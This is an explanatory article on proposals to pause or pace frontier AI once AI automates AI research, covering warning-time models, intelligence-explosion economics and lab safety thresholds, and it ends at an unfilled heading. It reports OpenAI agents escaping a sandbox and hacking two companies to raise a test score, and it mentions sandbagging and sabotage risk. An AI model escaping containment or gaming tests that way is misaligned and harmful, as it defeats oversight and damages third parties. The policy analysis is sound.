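# Slowing AI development when AI begins to automate AI research

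## What is proposed, and why at this point in AI development

The proposal is for the developers of the most capable AI systems to stop or slow development once those systems can do much of the work of building their own successors. Its supporters include researchers, campaigners and, since the summer of 2026, the heads of several of the companies it would affect. They fear that research done largely by machines would move too fast for people to notice a dangerous system and act in time. They disagree about how much to slow down and whether AI has already reached that point. Some critics want development stopped altogether, while others think any slowdown would help China or needlessly delay progress.

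### How developers make a frontier model and put it to work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The computing power this takes is called compute. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can go back if something fails. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Testers look for dangerous abilities, engineers add safeguards, and the company sells access.

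Staff at AI companies often start using a model before its public release, which is called internal deployment. In a chart in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, separately marks when one model became available to its own staff and to outsiders. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover the weeks or months before it, when the new model may already be helping to build the next one.

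Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Tasks of both kinds differ in how much the person doing them has to decide. A junior employee fixes a broken export button when asked. A more experienced one gets only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under heavy load, and works out the method. Senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude now does much of the work at the first two levels but is clearly weaker than people at the third. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, though lines of code are a poor measure of research.

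Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems develop ideas, write code, run experiments and analyse results with less and less human labour. Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It is called full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

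Warning time is the calendar time between the first usable sign that a system is dangerous and the point after which nobody can contain it. If testers discover in March that a model can copy itself onto outside servers, and by September its successors do this too well for anyone to remove them, the warning time was six months. A pause is a complete stop of a defined activity, as when every company halts the training of new frontier models for half a year. A throttle lets development continue under a speed limit, such as a rule that no company may more than double the compute of its largest training run within a year. A waiting period delays only the use of a new model to improve future models. Under a three-month waiting period, a model that finishes training on 1 May may serve customers the same week but may not help to improve future models until 1 August.

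### The core argument

Supporters differ in emphasis, but most of them rely on some version of this reasoning:

1. AI systems speed up AI research, so each generation of models brings the next one sooner.
2. Abilities that make a model dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving its testers, then follow one another faster too.
3. Safety tests, laws and research on controlling AI do not speed up equally, so the warning time shrinks.
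4. Developers should therefore slow down where the acceleration begins, while people can still follow what the systems are doing.

The first step requires only that AI makes research noticeably faster, not full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic points out that this speedup is limited by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most five times faster. The company has already run into this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. It also allows that the trend may flatten, either because models never acquire good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this unlikely.

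Amdahl's law offers limited reassurance, because the slow part in Anthropic's example is a human check on the machine's work, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to automate that check next. Anthropic already has Claude automatically review proposed changes before they go in.

The third step, that laws and safety research will lag, is solid for laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The step is less certain for safety research, which is itself a kind of AI research that AI can speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had outdone two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. But humans had chosen the problem and written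 the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Much safety research has no comparable way to score results. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. It is therefore plausible that safety research will lag, but nobody has established by how much.

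### How this differs from the pause letter of 2023

Calls for a pause are older than the worry about automating AI research. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

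The Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training models "more powerful than GPT-4". It wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This definition did not consider what a model could do or whether anyone used it to build other models. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for linking pauses to tests for dangerous abilities, makes the same observation about the moratorium calls of the time. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% already thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

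A size trigger has the advantage that outsiders can in principle measure chips and electricity. But it would have stopped a large model that was useless for AI research and allowed a smaller one that was good at it. The pause's fixed term could also have ended before the work was finished, since the institute conceded that its wider governance programme would take longer than six months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers intend) would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks today's models show researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. If he is right, a month of delay is more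 useful now than it was then. But the models worth studying are also starting to speed up the development of their successors, so the useful period for a slowdown may be short.

### How the idea entered public debate in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei still considered it untenable to stop AI development, or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He took this position in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood excerpts, even though he estimated there that AI was perhaps only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

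Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* followed on 4 June, according to Scientific American. The company wrote that the world would be better off with an option to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, so that society and alignment research could catch up. It said this would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause along with other leading developers. It thought that stopping alone would do little except change who was in front.

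Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, mocked the company for warning of catastrophe and then racing ahead, according to Outlook Business. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the post a rhetorical play before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing. Neither criticism addresses the argument, but a promise to slow down only once a verification system exists doesn't require the company to change anything until someone builds one.

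On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

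A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

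The signatories asked for tools, not for anyone to slow down in July 2026. Much of the early criticism missed this difference, as Mowshowitz complained. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The wording attracted an unusual list of signatories. The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026) that more than 1,100 people had signed by the day of publication, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz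 reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

People with very different views could sign because the text leaves so much open. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. One of his colleagues signed while opposing any stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the text played down the danger. He objected in particular to phrases such as "strengthen oversight", which suggest that ordinary precautions would be enough against systems that improve themselves. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies expect automation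 soon and worry about it, but they offer little support for any particular way of slowing AI development.

By September some people were asking for more than preparation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

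Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in the middle of that month and called for an actual reduction in speed. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents does. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

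1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
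3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the later parts of the essay, he favours capability gates: a model that reaches a defined level of ability would go no further until its developer had shown evidence of specific safety properties. He calls these gates checkpoints, a term also used for saved copies of a model. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and would use the time for alignment, better testing, tighter operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

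Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within days, but the governments that would have to act did not. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race.

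In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went some way towards meeting that objection by outlining legislation that included speed limits on self-improvement and a waiting period for new models. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would welcome a pause that included every relevant party. That question distinguishes people who oppose a full halt because they expect rivals to cheat from people who would oppose it even if everyone complied.

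The value of any method of slowing AI development depends on whether it can be verified, whether it can withstand competition, and whether it comes early enough. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. A company or country that quietly carried on could also take the lead. On timing, Anthropic itself notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, while Amodei says the acceleration began last summer.

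## How automated research shortens the warning time

How early a slowdown has to begin depends on the warning time, which gets shorter when AI speeds up research. The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Suppose testers see the first sign of a dangerous ability, and developers working at the ordinary pace would need another twelve months to build a system that nobody can contain. A speed-up factor of 2 cuts that warning time to six months, a factor of 4 cuts it to three months, and a factor of 10 cuts it to 1.2 months.

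People also need time to respond. Say it takes four months for a company to confirm the finding, for other companies and the government to accept it, and for everyone to stop the dangerous work.

| Speed-up factor | Warning time | Margin after a four-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 4 months | none |
| 4 | 3 months | 1 month too late |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 2.8 months too late |

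Doubling the pace of research uses up six of the eight spare months, and tripling it uses up all eight. The pace could triple while research is still well short of full automation. If AI did three quarters of the work ten times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run about three times as fast overall.

The table assumes that the speed-up factor stays constant after the warning. If the factor is 2 for the first half of the distance and 4 for the second, the warning time is four and a half months, and the margin is two weeks rather than two months. AI can also help the people who respond. If AI cut their response time from four months to two, some margin would remain until the speed-up factor reached 6.

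How much AI can help defenders depends on the danger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think defenders could keep pace in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The paper appeared on 28 September with 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

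### When progress accelerates by itself

A feedback loop determines whether the speed-up factor keeps rising. Research output depends on compute and on human and AI labour. Better AI adds labour, since a developer can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement in AI adds more research input than the next improvement requires.

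Chan and colleagues express this with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, roughly how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress; if it is lower, progress less than doubles because some of the added researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If β is 1, doubling the software's quality halves the percentage improvement that the same labour yields. For simplicity, the equation leaves out compute.

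Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency, A, lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort, E, therefore grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually quote the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

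Chan and colleagues model a case above the line using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace, and the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, the software is about 500 times better and progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

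If instead λ = 0.7 and β = 1, r is below the threshold, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last: 4.5 months, then 5.5, then 6.8. In the same 17 months, the software improves only eightfold, and by the end progress has slowed to about half its initial speed.

The 17-month estimate in the first case is shaky because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output. In the standard model, as described in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), λ is at most 1. If both λ and β were half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

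It is also uncertain whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1. They measured research labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower. The true r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run.

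A low r would not by itself preserve the warning time. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by ten all at once, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1 as before. Progress immediately becomes five times faster. It then slows with every doubling but takes more than a year to return to its old pace, so a warning worth twelve months of ordinary progress lasts only about three. The acceleration feeds itself only if r > 1, but even without that, a large one-off jump can use up the warning time before a four-month response is complete.

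The jump in labour could be much larger than tenfold. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts only the chips needed to run them.

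### The compute bottleneck

Automated researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Twenty million of them sharing a company's existing hardware would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If progress depends that heavily on experiments, extra thinking may do little to speed it up.

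The dispute depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that software alone cannot produce runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This objection is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Nobody knows whether they can. Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call those findings inconclusive.

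Better algorithms may also need more chips to deliver their full benefit. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

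Those who expect an acceleration anyway have several replies. Researchers already use small runs to predict the results of large ones, and AI researchers might get better at this or find methods that need fewer experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's algorithms may favour large scale because developers kept buying more chips and looked for methods that used them. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, though building chip factories and data centres takes years.

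The compute objection is strongest against forecasts of tenfold or hundredfold speed-ups, but it gives less reason to expect enough warning time. A four-month response would still be just in time if research sped up by a factor of 3. To keep the speed-up at or below that level, at least a third of the research process would have to stay at its old speed however good the AI became. Experiments could well account for that third, but only the companies have the data to check.

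Chan and colleagues also discuss other factors that could slow AI progress. Human text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although models can increasingly learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Some research tasks may resist automation, but they found no data on which ones. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues still conclude that there is a coherent path to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI accelerates progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less, but they consider the evidence preliminary and the evidence on compute mixed.

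### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how close AI is to the point where progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition does not require full automation. It multiplies three quantities and asks whether the product exceeds 1:

1. How much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they set this to 1.
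2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency grows. They put this at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

Nobody has properly measured the second quantity, the gain in research productivity for each point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, this gain must be larger than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

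Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. To reach 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

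That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. The fourfold figure comes from employees' own impressions and is very likely too high, which would leave AI further from the threshold. But the paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems' capabilities, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

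An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest on work that a computer can check easily, such as making a program run faster, and may remain much weaker at choosing a new research direction. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements at low cost at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements as they spent more. The agents' result came from a single run. If the pattern is general, adding millions of AI researchers would speed up research much less than one would expect from their number. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check.

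### How far an acceleration might go

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much AI progress would speed up after AI takes over AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Three years of progress in one year is an average speed-up factor of 3, which is enough to eliminate the margin in the four-month example. On their figures, the response in that example would more likely than not come too late.

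Their model takes four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of r, how quickly extra parallel labour loses value, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden call the model "extremely basic" and put little faith in the specific numbers. The last input is the weakest, as they estimated it by interviewing people about possible efficiency gains. One of them conceded on LessWrong that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes.

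In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert put a 20% chance on the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and better software, tripling in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) put the chance at 8%. These figures are compatible with Forethought's, which concern what would follow automation rather than whether it arrives by 2029. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, says that some observers expect rapid acceleration, while others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

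The papers that take an explosion seriously share contributors, so they are less independent than readers might assume from their number. Davidson is also an author of the September paper with Hinton and Bengio. Whitfill helped produce its estimates of r, wrote the compute study with Wu, and worked with her on the Cunningham paper. The papers agree mostly because a small group of researchers is drawing on the same limited data.

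The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimates the warning time in stages. Its 2025 takeoff forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, sets out milestones that run from an AI that codes better than the best engineers, through one that outperforms the best AI researchers, to superintelligence. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would take alone, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research, a factor that rises with each milestone.

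The time people would need and the factor by which AI speeds up the work are both largely judgement, since no human team has ever gone from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Errors in the two estimates also multiply. A step that would take people eight years takes less than four months if AI speeds up the work 25 times. If the step would take people sixteen years and the speedup is only 12.5 times, it takes more than fifteen months. A response that needs four months would finish too late in the first case and with almost a year to spare in the second.

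Many of these models treat progress as a smooth curve, but developers release AI in generations. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between one AI system and its improved successor shrinks towards zero. A fixed training time therefore restrains an explosion, but it does not necessarily help the people watching for danger. If a training run takes three months and the speed-up factor is 4, each new model brings a year of ordinary progress. The first model to show the warning sign could then be followed immediately by one that nobody can contain. Developers can reduce this risk by improving a model in smaller steps after its main training run, provided that somebody tests it after each step.

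The start of a self-reinforcing acceleration is also hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process like an epidemic, with a reproduction number for whether improvements grow (above 1) or fade (below 1) from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. In Chan and colleagues' worked case, progress is only 31% faster after the first four and a half months, which observers could easily attribute to a good quarter or a new shipment of chips. A developer that waits for visible acceleration before slowing down will have lost part of its warning time.

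## AI research thresholds in developers' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set AI research thresholds, which are levels of contribution to AI research that a model must reach before extra duties apply to its developer. Depending on the policy, the company must then publish a report, tighten its security or stop development, so thresholds that look alike can have very different consequences.

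### The thresholds and their consequences

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), either of two conditions crosses the AI research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed or soon will, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration. If extra compute and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the speed would bring an 81-fold gain, the equivalent of two normal years.

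OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 figure and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3, which OpenAI gives as an example of a generation, would take about four weeks.

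Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become "substantially" faster than in the past. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the higher level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

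| Policy and level | Threshold | Who decides | What must follow | What lets the company continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the speed of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report, with outside review if the public version leaves out important information | A judgement that the benefits justify the risks; a delay is compulsory only in two competitive situations |
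| OpenAI, High | AI equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | Having those controls in place |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Same as above | A halt to further development | Safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI has yet to specify in the framework |
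| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Security level 3; a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use | Acceptable remaining risk and adequate security; further development needs no safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any team improving AI | Same as above | Security level 4, which the company says the whole industry must adopt; a safety case as above | Same as above |

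A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND, a research institute that ranks security measures by the strength of the attackers they can withstand. At level 3, no one acting alone should be able to access the model's weights. Level 4 adds further isolation of the weights and better protection of data centres.

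Neither Meta's framework of February 2025 nor xAI's of August 2025 set a threshold for AI research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control.

Anthropic's threshold mainly triggers reporting. The company lists safeguards for models at this level, such as logging all important AI development work and having AI search the logs for suspicious activity. But it describes such plans as public goals that it will grade itself against, and says they are "not hard commitments". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop the company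 from proceeding. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If the pace of research had doubled, two months of ordinary progress would occur in that time.

Google DeepMind's levels trigger safeguards, but the company may keep training a model that has crossed the threshold because it explicitly exempts further development from the safety case. Using that model as a researcher could require a safety case, but only if Google DeepMind classes the work as high-risk internal deployment. The rule might then restrict how the model helps to build its successor. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the stricter security in this version but calls the new section on governance thin.

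Only OpenAI promises to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and only at the Critical level. The promise depends on OpenAI recognising that it has reached that level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities and for sandbagging (performing worse in tests than in real use), but not for self-improvement. Because a company has an interest in not halting its most valuable project, a finding that a model is below the Critical level would be easier to believe if it came from independent testing.

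### How Anthropic gave up its pause pledge

Anthropic also used to promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It made this commitment in the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. Under a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could not even store a model that had passed a capability threshold unless it had the required safeguards or took interim steps.

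Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In the same revision, it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it had concluded that this ability was less dangerous than it first thought. Reaching that threshold would now lead to more testing rather than automatically to stricter safeguards. In March 2025, the company split the AI research threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, meant fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level meant dramatically accelerating AI progress.

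On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, the kind of document that crossing the threshold would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer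 should do, and declined to commit to the second list on its own.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, expected complaints about the loss of "hard commitments". He replied that the old promise had never been as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The newsletter Transformer was harsher, headlining its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

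Karnofsky is right about the small print, but the old policy still made Anthropic change a public promise before it could go ahead without the required safeguards. It no longer has to. Anthropic must now delay development in only two situations, both of which involve a model past its AI research threshold:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
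2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic's argument about competition supports a conditional pledge, but it does not settle what the company should do when it is unsure about its rivals. Under its policy, Anthropic may continue unless the evidence about competitors is clear. It could instead have promised to pause unless it had clear evidence that a less careful competitor was close behind. The policy says that in many cases Anthropic will not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. The promise to delay will therefore seldom take effect in a close race between secretive companies.

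Anthropic clarified in April, in version 3.1 of its safety policy, that it may still pause whenever it likes. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has since delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. Such a delay may be useful, but outsiders cannot plan around it, and the company can end it without giving a reason.

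Anthropic has also redefined the threshold twice since February. In April it specified that the pace of AI progress must double, not just the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but help from AI doubled it again, the pace would be the same as before, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

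There is a sensible argument for basing the threshold on the actual pace of AI progress, since the warning time depends on that pace and not on how slow progress would have been without AI's help. But if a chip shortage had been holding progress back, the pace could double within months of new chips arriving, and a threshold that ignored AI's earlier help would have given no warning. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define in workable terms, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible additions.

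### What OpenAI did when it reached a Critical level

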